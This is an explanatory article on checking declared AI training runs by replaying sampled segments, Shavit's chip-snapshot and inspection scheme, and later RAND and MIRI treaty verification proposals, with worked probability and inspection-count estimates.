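# Re-executing declared training runs as a way to verify AI rules and treaties

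## What does it mean to check a training run by repeating part of it?

Replay is a proposed method for checking how a company or a state trained an AI model. The developer declares what it did, and an inspector re-executes a few randomly chosen parts of the declared computation to see whether they give the declared results. Since 2023 researchers have proposed using replay to enforce national rules and international agreements on AI, such as a limit on the computing used for a single model or a ban on training with certain data. So far the work consists of related designs and some small experiments.

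Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same chips and differ at most in their code and data. An inspector who walks through a data center therefore learns little about what its owner is training. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with centrifuges, which can produce reactor fuel or, if the operator runs them for longer and in another configuration, material for bombs. To tell a lawful training run from an unlawful one, an AI inspector needs evidence about the computation itself.

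### What a training run leaves behind

A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, which are simply numbers, billions of them in a large model. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples from the training data, measures the model's error on them, and works out the gradient: how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. It then shifts all the weights a small way in the direction that reduces the error:

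Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · gₜ

Here Wₜ stands for all the weights after step t, gₜ for the gradient on the next batch, and η for the learning rate, a setting that controls the size of the shift. A large run may repeat this step millions of times, on thousands of chips, over weeks or months. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on rounded numbers. Shavit puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A single Nvidia H100 chip at full speed would take about ten years to do that many operations.

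Replay is possible because each new set of weights depends only on the current state of the run, the next batch and the settings. Developers already save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, and anyone who holds one can restart the run from that point without repeating the earlier steps. If the training program also keeps running averages of past gradients, as many do, the checkpoint must include those too. The developer declares a training transcript, which consists of the checkpoints, the settings, the random seeds and the data in the order of use.

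### Prover, Verifier and covert adversary

Researchers call the two parties the Prover and the Verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. The Prover owns the chips and makes the declaration, and the Verifier checks it. In domestic oversight, the Prover is a company and the Verifier is a regulator. Under a treaty, the Prover may be a government acting together with its companies, and the Verifier may be a rival state or an international body.

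Shavit treats the Prover as a covert adversary, one that may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya explains why this assumption makes the Verifier's task much easier. A covert adversary fails as soon as one attempt is detected, whereas an openly hostile attacker can try again after every failure. The Prover therefore has reason to stay honest whenever the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain from cheating. This lets the Verifier leave most of the computation unchecked. The Prover can't escape by refusing inspection, because Shavit would count a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

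### One replay, step by step

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this procedure to settle disputes over who owns a model and to check training that a developer had outsourced to other people's computers. Its Verifier replayed the stretches of training in which the weights had changed most, because Jia and colleagues expected a forger's errors to be easiest to see there. Shavit applied the idea to government oversight in 2023, and later versions mostly pick the stretches at random.

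In a typical version, the Prover first commits to its transcript by computing a hash of each checkpoint and each batch of data and giving the hashes to the Verifier. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but if the Prover later alters the file, the hash will no longer match. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) uses a compact way to commit to thousands of files. The Prover hashes the files, combines the hashes and hashes them again, and continues until one hash remains for the whole set. The Prover can later reveal any one file and prove that it belonged to the set without revealing the rest.

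The Verifier chooses which segments to check only after the Prover has committed. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighboring checkpoints. A Prover that knew the choice in advance could compute those segments honestly and invent the others, so Nguyen and colleagues base the choice on a random value that does not exist until the Prover has committed, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger.

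The Prover now supplies the checkpoints from the start and end of the segment and the data batches used in between. After checking these against the hashes, the Verifier loads the starting checkpoint and repeats the training with the declared data, order and number of steps. In Shavit's design this happens on an isolated set of chips that both parties trust, so the Verifier's staff never see the raw model or data.

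The Verifier then compares its final weights with those the Prover declared. The two will rarely match exactly, because chips may add rounded numbers in different orders, so the Verifier accepts any difference below a small tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues divide the difference by the distance the weights moved during the segment. An honest segment then scores close to 0. If the Prover did no work and submitted the same checkpoint as both start and end, the score is 1.

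Using hashes alone, the Verifier can also check that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last segment ends with the finished model. Nguyen and colleagues note that without this check a Prover could commit to the segments of one run and submit the model from another. A Prover might also stay under a limit on computing by reporting one long run as several short ones, each supposedly "initialized" where the last one stopped. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring that starting weights come from a known random-number generator and a short seed, which the Verifier can check.

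### How much a small sample can catch

Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, and small numerical differences would build up until the results no longer matched, even if the declaration were true. Replaying a random sample of segments takes much less computing. Suppose a Prover divides a run into 1,000 equal segments, of which 50 are false, and the Verifier replays 20 at random. Each draw has a 95 percent chance of picking a true segment, so the chance of missing every false one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The Verifier catches the Prover about 64 percent of the time, using about 2 percent of the original computing.

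Replaying 59 segments raises the chance of catching the Prover to 95 percent, and replaying 90 raises it to 99. The length of the run hardly affects these chances. If the run had 100,000 segments of the same size and 5 percent of them were false, 20 draws would still catch the Prover 64 percent of the time, while repeating only 0.02 percent of the computing. By Cankaya's rule, a 64 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a Prover that would lose more than about 1.6 times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating. If a Prover cheats in the same way on two runs and the Verifier replays 20 segments of each, the chance of catching it at least once is 87 percent.

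Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on small networks by fabricating 10, 30 or 50 percent of each run and replaying ten segments. The formula predicts that at most 35, 3 and 0.1 percent of the fabricated runs should pass, respectively, and the measured shares were 31 to 49 percent, 2 to 4 percent, and zero. The worst case was an image classifier with a tenth of its run fabricated, where 22 of 45 runs passed. In 21 of those 22, by chance, none of the segments drawn was fabricated. In the other, the Verifier drew a segment whose first 35 of 50 steps were genuine, and the tolerance was loose enough to let it through. The results therefore support the formula, provided the comparison can distinguish a fabricated segment from a genuine one. It is harder to say whether it can do so on large models, since these networks had at most 500,000 weights, against 175 billion in GPT-3.

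The same formula shows that sampling is weak against brief tampering. Tampering that affects every step, such as corrupted gradients throughout the run, spoils every segment, so a single draw can expose it. But a Prover that falsifies only one segment in 1,000, perhaps to plant a hidden behavior in the model, has a 98 percent chance of escaping 20 draws. Replay therefore suits rules about the bulk of a training run much better than rules about one brief act within it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) classes checkpoint replay as cheap, with a statistical rather than cryptographic guarantee.

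The Prover must also not know which segments will be checked until it has committed to the entire run, so it has to store every checkpoint until then. One checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes, so 1,000 of them may fill a petabyte or more. Nguyen and colleagues cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by letting the Prover commit after each pass through the data, learn which segments the Verifier wants, and delete the checkpoints for the others. But if the total number of draws is fixed, a Prover that has seen the last one knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently, so that the Prover can't use earlier draws to predict later ones.

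### Four things a Verifier has to establish

Even a perfect replay leaves much of a treaty unverified. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, starts from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency and divides the Verifier's task into four subgoals. If the Verifier achieves all four, the Prover has not broken the rules through large-scale use of AI chips, defined as thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

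| Subgoal | Violation it addresses | What replay contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A: Declared uses are true | The Prover declares a different run from the one it carried out | The central test |
| 1.B: Declared uses obey the rules | The Prover truthfully declares a forbidden run and hopes that nobody notices | A reliable transcript, on which the Verifier can run further tests |
| 2.A: All computing on known chips is accounted for | The Prover trains an undeclared model in a declared data center | Confirmation of the declared work only |
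| 2.B: There are no hidden chips | The Prover trains a model in an undeclared data center | None |

Replay alone is not enough even to check that a declaration is true. Baker and colleagues distinguish between a declaration's faithfulness and its uniqueness. A declaration is faithful if running the declared program produces the declared results, which replay can test. It is unique if the Prover could not, in practice, have produced a faithful declaration without doing the declared work, which replay alone can't establish. For instance, a Prover might submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of a disguised data file. The code would give the declared result every time the Verifier ran it, although no training had taken place. Baker and colleagues therefore combine replay with constraints on what a transcript may look like, but say it is unclear which constraints would be sufficient.

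Replay gives the Verifier good reason to believe the transcript, but a true transcript can still describe a forbidden run. To check whether the run was lawful, the Verifier can use the transcript to calculate the FLOP, search the data for prohibited material such as certain biological sequences, or test the finished model's abilities. Shavit gives an example of a rule that would need several of these tests at once, under which a model that has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on writing code must not exceed a set score on a benchmark.

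Replay can only check runs that the Prover has declared. Suppose a state has 10,000 known chips, declares a lawful run on 6,000, and trains a forbidden model on the other 4,000. Every segment the Verifier draws will match, because the declared run is genuine. To find the second run, the Verifier needs compute accounting, which compares the declared work with what the known chips could have done. If the 4,000 chips were instead in a building the Verifier didn't know about, compute accounting would also miss the run, because the declared work would match the capacity of the 6,000 known chips.

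Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a rational Prover will cheat where detection is least likely. If replay exposed 99 percent of false declarations but inspectors had only a 10 percent chance of finding a hidden data center, the overall chance of detection would be closer to 10 percent. This approximation ignores the cost of building a secret data center and the possibility of spreading small violations over several subgoals. Still, it implies that better replay adds little to a treaty once another way of cheating is easier.

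The published proposals reflect this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international control of AI and finds that three include re-running declared work. Those three also monitor chips through mechanisms both on and outside the chip. Baker and colleagues pair replay with power meters and similar sensors. The meters help the Verifier estimate how much computing the chips did, but they can't confirm that a declared run produced the declared model, so replay is used to check that. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes on only part of the task. It describes a device that records traffic in and out of a cluster, as evidence that declarations are true and that known chips are accounted for, but it does not address hidden chips.

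## How would the 2023 proposal catch a forbidden training run?

Replay can confirm the runs that a Prover declares, but a Prover with a forbidden run to hide will leave it out of the declaration. To catch such runs, Shavit's 2023 proposal would have each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model in its memory. The Prover would then have to produce a training transcript that accounts for every fingerprint. Governments would also track each chip from factory to owner, so that inspectors know which chips to examine. The aim is to detect any forbidden run above a certain size within weeks or months, even if a government's own hackers try to conceal it, without affecting personal computers.

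### Weight snapshots

A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them into pieces, called shards, and spread the shards over many chips. Each shard contains millions or billions of numbers, which the chip updates after every training step, so during training the chip's memory always holds some of the model's latest weights.

Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, copy this shard at random moments. The firmware would briefly freeze the chip, send the copy to the ordinary processor beside it, and compute a hash of the copy. The Prover keeps the copy, which is the weight snapshot, in its own storage. The hash either stays on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a server that the Verifier trusts, in which case the chip can't resume work until the server acknowledges it.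 The Verifier can later demand the snapshot and check it against the hash.

Snapshots have to be taken at random times because a Prover that could predict the next one could swap harmless weights into memory just beforehand. But they can be rare. In Shavit's examples, each chip takes one every ten days on average, so a chip that works on a run for 30 days has a 95 percent chance of recording at least one. More frequent snapshots would slow training, because the chips work in sync and the others may have to wait while one is frozen.

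A Prover could defeat the logging by installing firmware that takes no snapshots. The chips' hardware would therefore have to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which would have to sign only versions that keep the log. Shavit notes that Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. A Prover might still reinstall an older version, or delay the update until just before an inspection, so the chips would also have to block old versions and report early that they had updated. These measures assume an honest manufacturer, because one that colluded with the Prover could sign firmware with a hidden way to switch the logging off.

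The firmware must also find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. The Prover could declare where they are, and the chip could log the compiled program along with the snapshot so that the Verifier can check the declared location afterwards. A more intrusive option is for a trusted server to approve each program before the chip will run it, much as Apple approves apps for the iPhone.

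### Accounting for every snapshot

The Verifier can't determine from the hash of a single shard how large the model was or what it was trained on, so the Prover must also supply hashes of a matching training transcript for each snapshot. The two sides then replay a segment of that transcript on the isolated chips they both trust, and check that part of the resulting weights closely matches the recorded shard. If it does, the Verifier can use the transcript to check whether the run followed the rules.

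Shavit defends this test by arguing that training with other data or settings is extremely unlikely to produce the same shard. Even if each weight were rounded to a single bit, a shard of a million weights could take 2^1,000,000 different values. A Prover that trained on forbidden data and declared something else would need a false transcript that leads, through believable steps, to the same weights.

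Nobody knows how hard it would be to build one. Shavit calls the missing method Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A protocol is J-efficient if the Verifier can run its check in time J, and F-hard if a Prover needs at least time F to construct a passing transcript that differs substantially from the true one in its data or settings. A good protocol would have a small J and a very large F. This problem is harder than the Proof-of-Learning of Jia and colleagues, where the forger has the finished model and the training data but not the order in which the developer used the data. Here the Prover has the true transcript and may be willing to use twice the original run's computing to hide it.

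Shavit leaves the protocol to future work but suggests some partial defenses. The firmware could, for example, log a hash of the settings and data before training starts, when the Prover can't yet know which weights the snapshots will capture. It is not obvious how to extend this to reinforcement learning, where the model produces some of the training data during training.

The Prover must keep transcripts for small runs as well as large ones. Without a matching transcript, the Verifier can't tell whether a shard came from a small experiment or a large model. Since the Prover doesn't know which chips the inspectors will pick, it has to keep records of nearly everything its monitored chips do. Shavit lists finding a less burdensome way to show that a chip took part only in a short run as an open problem.

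### From factory to owner

Snapshots are useful only on chips the Verifier knows about. Shavit thinks governments could count AI chips where they are made, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips that advanced. An international group of governments would monitor the production lines, for instance with continuous video of key machines, and would look for new factories by tracking sales of the lithography equipment such factories need. The silicon then goes to other companies for cutting and packaging. If any of it disappeared on the way, whoever held it last would be responsible.

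The group would enter each chip's unique number in a directory when the chip reached its owner, and update the entry whenever the owner resold the chip or reported it damaged. It would investigate any owner who claimed to have lost a large number of chips. Random inspections would also test the directory, since an owner who had secretly sold a chip could not produce it.

Current tracking falls far short of this. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, offers outside estimates of how much computing the largest developers use. Stewart (2026), in the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia. A directory started now would be incomplete unless it found those chips.

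Inspectors could not close the gap by concentrating on the best-known companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. However, the US and Chinese governments could together register roughly four fifths of the computing capacity delivered since 2022, because 72 percent of it went to the United States and about 10 percent to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief* for November).

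### The chain of guarantees

Under the 2023 proposal, anyone training a large forbidden model would have to use chips that the Verifier knows about. Some of those chips will take snapshots of the weights during the run, and the Prover must report each snapshot with a training transcript. If the Prover hides the snapshots, inspectors will probably examine at least one of the chips involved and find out. If it reports them with a false transcript, the Verifier will detect this by replaying the run. If the transcript is true, the Verifier will see from it that the run broke the rules.

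Every step depends on the others. If the directory is incomplete, the Prover can train on unlisted chips while inspections of the listed ones find no violation. If the firmware fails to log, inspectors may pick the right chip and find nothing on it. Without inspections, the Prover can report invented logs or leave some out. If false transcripts can pass the replay, the Prover can explain every snapshot as part of some lawful run, however good the chips and the directory are. This last weakness is the most serious because it is an unsolved research problem, whereas the directory and the firmware mainly require engineering and political agreement. Shavit presents the proposal as a set of open problems that would be sufficient to solve, and accepts that the guarantees would have to be reduced if some cannot be solved.

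### Why inspectors would examine the chips

Each chip could send in its own log, with a signed statement of which firmware it was running. This would be much easier, but Shavit expects that such remote reports might deter most Provers and not a determined state. The Prover keeps the chips in its own buildings, and hardware-security researchers generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its signatures and firmware checks. A Prover that extracted a chip's secret key, for example, could sign a false log.

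But most of these attacks damage the chip, and Shavit argues that the damage would be almost impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip came in packaging that shows whether it has been opened. The chip therefore doesn't have to resist every attack, as long as an inspector can tell afterwards that it was attacked. Some later designs don't rely on the Prover's chips at all.

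An inspector would first check that the chip's serial number is the one the Verifier asked for. The inspector would then read the logged hashes, for comparison with the transcripts the Prover has reported, and examine the logging hardware for tampering. The inspection could happen in the data center or at a neutral site. A Prover that didn't want foreign inspectors in its buildings could remove the storage drives from a server and ship the rest.

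### How many chips to inspect

The Verifier needs to find only one chip that took part in the forbidden run and either recorded it or shows signs of tampering. Shavit calculates the number of inspections as:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · (Tₘ / T)

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the probability of detection that the Verifier wants.
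- H is the size above which a run counts as large, in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day.
- C is the number of chips the Prover owns.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.

The smallest number of chips that can do H operations in T days is H/(a·T). Dividing by C gives the chance that a chip picked at random took part in the run. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the chance that a participating chip took at least one snapshot during the period. The product of these two probabilities is the chance that one inspection succeeds, and the logarithms convert it into the number of inspections needed to bring the chance of missing every time down to 1 − p. The final factor, Tₘ/T, is there because a run that lasts several periods goes through several rounds of inspection.

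Training PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, took 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can do about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so a run of that size needs about 29,600 chip-days, or 988 chips for 30 days. If the Prover hides those 988 chips among 100,000, a random inspection has a 0.99 percent chance of picking one of them. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day over a 30-day window, 95 percent of the 988 will hold a snapshot, so each inspection has a 0.94 percent chance of success. To be 90 percent confident of catching the run, the Verifier must inspect about 244 chips a month, or 2,980 a year, which is 3 percent of the 100,000.

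The number of inspections needed falls steeply as the size of the run increases. With the same stock of 100,000 chips, catching a run the size of GPT-3, about an eighth as large as PaLM, would take about 24,300 inspections a year, while catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 60.

The formula's 90 percent chance of catching a run applies only to runs that go on to at least 2H, because a snapshot from before the run reaches H doesn't prove a violation. The Prover could have stopped there. To be equally sure of catching a run that stops at PaLM's size, the Verifier would have to set H at half that size and inspect about 490 chips a month. On the other hand, Shavit assumes that the chips always work at full speed. At half speed, the Prover would need twice as many, and the Verifier could meet the original target with about 122 inspections a month.

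A Prover gains little by trading chips for time. If it spread the PaLM-sized run over 300 days, it would need only 99 chips, but it would face ten rounds of 244 inspections and still have about a 90 percent chance of being caught. If it used 9,900 chips for three days, most of them would take no snapshot, but the large number of chips would raise the chance of detection to 99.8 percent. Shavit proves that using more chips for less time never helps the Prover, and calculates that stretching a run to as much as 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent.

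The Prover would gain more by splitting the run among several companies, each contributing a small share of its chips. A government could order its companies to do this. The Verifier would then have to treat all the chips in the country, or the world, as one stock.

### A worldwide inspectorate

Shavit estimates how many chips inspectors would have to examine to catch a forbidden training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 percent chance of catching such a run anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, they would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

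The estimate is useful mainly as a sign that the number of inspectors needed is in the hundreds, not the tens of thousands. Shavit assumes, without a trial, that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four every working day. The figure also leaves out the work of checking transcripts. A chip that has been busy all month will hold about three snapshots, so 232,000 inspections could yield nearly 700,000 snapshots a year, each of which needs a matching transcript. Shavit doesn't estimate the overhead of checking the transcripts, but expects it to grow in proportion to the Prover's total computing, and says Provers would accept an overhead of 1 percent much more easily than one of 20 percent.

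### The same calculation for 2026

Developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). For the stock of chips, one can use the largest AI data center known to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. The site's chips need not be H100s, because the formula uses only their combined speed, a·C.

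If H is 10²⁶ FLOP, the run would occupy the equivalent of 38,600 H100s for 30 days, or 5.5 percent of the site. With the other settings unchanged, the Verifier would need to inspect 43 chips a month, or about 520 a year. This is fewer than in the PaLM example because the run is 39 times as large, while the site is only seven times as large. At Shavit's rate, one inspector could check that many chips in about six months of each year.

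A limit of 10²⁶ may be too high. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and IT之家 reports a warning that this limit could miss some capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵. At that level the New Carlisle site would need about 440 inspections a month, ten times as many as at 10²⁶. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

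The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and eight inspections a month would be enough to catch a run that size at New Carlisle. But most published figures for training runs are outside estimates, which can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more (Bachler 2026, *AI leaders say they want transparency*). If Grok 4 had used a thirtieth as much compute, the Verifier would need about 263 inspections a month to catch a run that size. Governments would want the developers' own numbers before choosing H.

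The inspection workload also changes as the industry grows. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), so with a fixed limit the number of inspections would more than triple every year. If the limit rose with the computing used for frontier models, which Epoch AI says has grown about fivefold a year, the number of inspections would fall by about a third each year, but a growing range of models would be below the limit. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site to be able to do more than 225 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month by the end of 2027. To catch a single run of that size there, inspectors would have to examine at least 540 chips a month.

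A rule based on something other than FLOP would face the same problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before its later training. A Verifier with a true transcript could measure the loss directly, but it would still have to find the run first, and its chance of doing so depends on how much of the chip stock the run used.

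### What the proposal would miss

By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that the plan requires. Shavit warns that governments may be unable to upgrade these chips or even find them. A Prover might also train on consumer graphics cards, but the links between them are much slower (64 gigabytes a second for one popular card, against 900 for the H100), so large runs would be slow and expensive. The system can't reliably detect runs small enough to be done on these unmonitored chips. Shavit expects the older chips to matter less as new ones get faster.

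Even new chips may escape the logging. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modeling, which the firmware can't easily distinguish from AI training. Shavit would also like to exempt some chips used for teaching and small research projects, where compliance would be too burdensome. Until someone finds a reliable way to recognize large-scale training, the guarantee covers only the chips that the Prover allows the Verifier to monitor. If a Prover with 100,000 H100s got an exemption for just 1 percent of them, those 1,000 chips could in principle complete a run of PaLM's size in a month.

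The proposal doesn't cover small-scale training. Shavit acknowledges that small models, and small modifications to large ones, can do serious harm, for example in drones used by terrorists. But enforcing rules on small-scale training would mean policing people's personal computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds.

The system also cannot recall a model that already exists. Once a forbidden run has finished, the Prover can copy the weights without leaving a trace, and others can use them on consumer hardware. Catching the run a month after it ends may be too late to contain the model. To catch it earlier, the Verifier could set H at a fraction of the real limit and inspect chips continuously, but the number of inspections would rise roughly in proportion, to about ten times as many with H at a tenth of the limit.

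## Which later proposals use replay, and for what rules?

Most proposals since 2024 treat replay as one method among several, and they use it for two kinds of rule. Some would let states keep training large models under agreed conditions and use replay to confirm that each run was the one declared. Others would stop large training runs and use replay to confirm that the chips were used for something else.

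The second use depends on compute accounting. If a random sample of the declared work proves genuine, and the declared work fills nearly all of the chips' time, too little time is left for a secret training run.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that works on verification, gives examples of both kinds. One is the claim that a data center does only inference (running finished models to answer requests), and another is that a training run used agreed code and data.

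### An early survey without replay

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs, such as runs above a FLOP limit. Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two rely on chips that report their location or activity.

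None of the ten methods is replay, although the inspectors would examine some of the records that replay needs. At a data center, they would read the chips' activity logs, an idea Wasil and colleagues take from Shavit, and look through the transcripts of large training runs. At a developer's offices, they would audit transcripts, interview staff and perhaps review code.

The weakness of this approach is that a Prover can falsify what the inspectors read. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs as a way to evade a data center inspection. An inspector who just reads a transcript can detect falsification only if the transcript is inconsistent or other evidence contradicts it. Energy use might provide such evidence, because it gives a rough figure for the computing a site has done, but Wasil and colleagues think such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Replay tests the transcript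 directly. Wasil and colleagues did not intend their list of verification methods to be comprehensive, so the omission of replay does not imply that they rejected it.

### A registry to show that no large run took place

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has worked mainly on the second kind of rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how a state could show that its known chips were not being used for a training run above an agreed size.

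In one proposal, the operator of each data center keeps a registry of what its chips do. The Verifier replays part of the registered work in a data center that both sides trust. The operator then argues that the chip time without a verified explanation is too little for a forbidden run.

The amount of chip time an operator can leave unexplained depends on the limit and the size of the site. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, a run of that size needs about 116,000 days of H100 time. A site with 10,000 H100 chips has 3.65 million chip-days in a year, so its operator would have to account for about 97 percent of them. Checking each month separately would be too lenient, because the operator could leave a third of the site's time unexplained every month and complete the run over two months.

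Now suppose the operator registers all of the site's time and hides the forbidden run behind false entries, which make up 3.2 percent of the registry. If all entries were the same size, the Verifier would need to replay 93 random entries to have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one false one. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run would take up only 0.32 percent of the registry, and the Verifier would need about 940 replays for the same chance. A ban on large runs therefore becomes harder to check as a state's lawful use of AI grows.

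The same calculation applies to all of a state's sites combined, because a Prover can split one run across several of them. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

Replay is optional in this scheme. Scher and Thiergart also consider classifying the chips' work from outside, for instance by power consumption, but they doubt this would work against a state determined to deceive. They have more hope for limits on bandwidth, which is how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text, so the chips can still run a model that answers requests, but it can't carry the gradients that chips exchange when training a model together. The Verifier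 would need physical access to the site but wouldn't have to see any code. A third option is a secure processor beside each chip, which could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work.

Scher and Thiergart's estimates of readiness favor these alternatives:

- Inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips immediately, if states let them in.
- Bandwidth limits would probably need only minor changes to existing technology.
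- One version of the secure processor could probably go through design and testing in less than two years, and operators could then add it to existing chips.
- Replay has to wait for a data center that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

They put such data centers among the projects that must start early, and judge that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research. These estimates date from 2024, but MIRI's *Summary* of March 2026 still presents replay as one of several options. It also gives a reason to want alternatives: the work to be replayed may be secret.

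A more recent design from the same institute gives replay a larger role. In Cankaya's system, network taps record a data center's traffic. To tell inference from training, the Verifier replays random samples in rooms with no connection to outside networks.

MIRI has also drafted an agreement that such methods would help verify. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of states that would limit the size of training runs and curb dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe AI applications. The coalition would track chips and check how their owners use them. Under the treaty text, parties would hand over checkpoints on request.

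That duty would help with replay but isn't the same thing. To replay a segment, the Verifier needs two neighboring checkpoints and the data and settings used between them. With a single checkpoint, it can test the model's capabilities, which may be all it wants. Because the draft limits the scale of training rather than banning it, replay could confirm both that a permitted run was as small as the developer declared and that the remaining chips were doing other work.

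### Replay as one of six layers

The RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues is mainly about rules that let training continue. One such rule would require developers to test future frontier models for how much they would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and would allow wide deployment only after developers deal with any unmanageable risk. Replay establishes that the tested model came out of the declared training run, so the developer can't submit a weaker model in its place, but it can't measure the risk itself.

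Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance, which they call layers. A complete version of any one layer could be enough by itself, and a treaty that used several would have backups if one failed.

| Layer | Evidence for the Verifier | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | Records that the chips keep of their own activity | Severe security problems, such as suppliers that one side doesn't trust; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
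| 2. Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| 3. Analog sensors, with replay | Replay of declared work, and power or similar readings that indicate the total computing done | Needs new sensors and probably separate trusted clusters |
| 4. Whistleblower programs | Confidential reports from staff | Depends on how many people know of a violation, and on their loyalty |
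| 5. Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well accomplices can lie |
| 6. National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted signals | More hostile, and hard for third parties to verify |

Replay belongs to the third layer, together with the sensors that supply the total for compute accounting. This layer could work with chips already in use, because the sensors sit outside the chips and the replay takes place on other machines. Shavit's snapshots, by contrast, require special firmware on each chip. Researchers would still have to develop tests for code and data designed to fool a replay, such as the disguised file of finished weights. They would also have to work out how much computing and power a given program should need at its most efficient, since a Prover could otherwise declare a wasteful version of its work and use the spare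 capacity for something else.

Replay is thus optional for the system as a whole, although one layer requires it. A treaty signed soon might have to do without replay, because Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology and could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues say they found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but their evidence is published work, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, and many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested.

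### Plan A would allow inference first and training later

The simplest way to obey a ban on training is to switch the chips off. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) points out that the technical tools for verification are not ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Better tools would let operators turn them back on. The post is by a self-described non-expert who wrote it partly with AI, but this point explains why anyone would replay inference even though the treaty would allow it.

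The most detailed scheme of this sort is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). It describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040, and Larsen, Dean and colleagues present it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to licensed data centers that each side could audit. These sites could do only verified inference at first, and verified training later.

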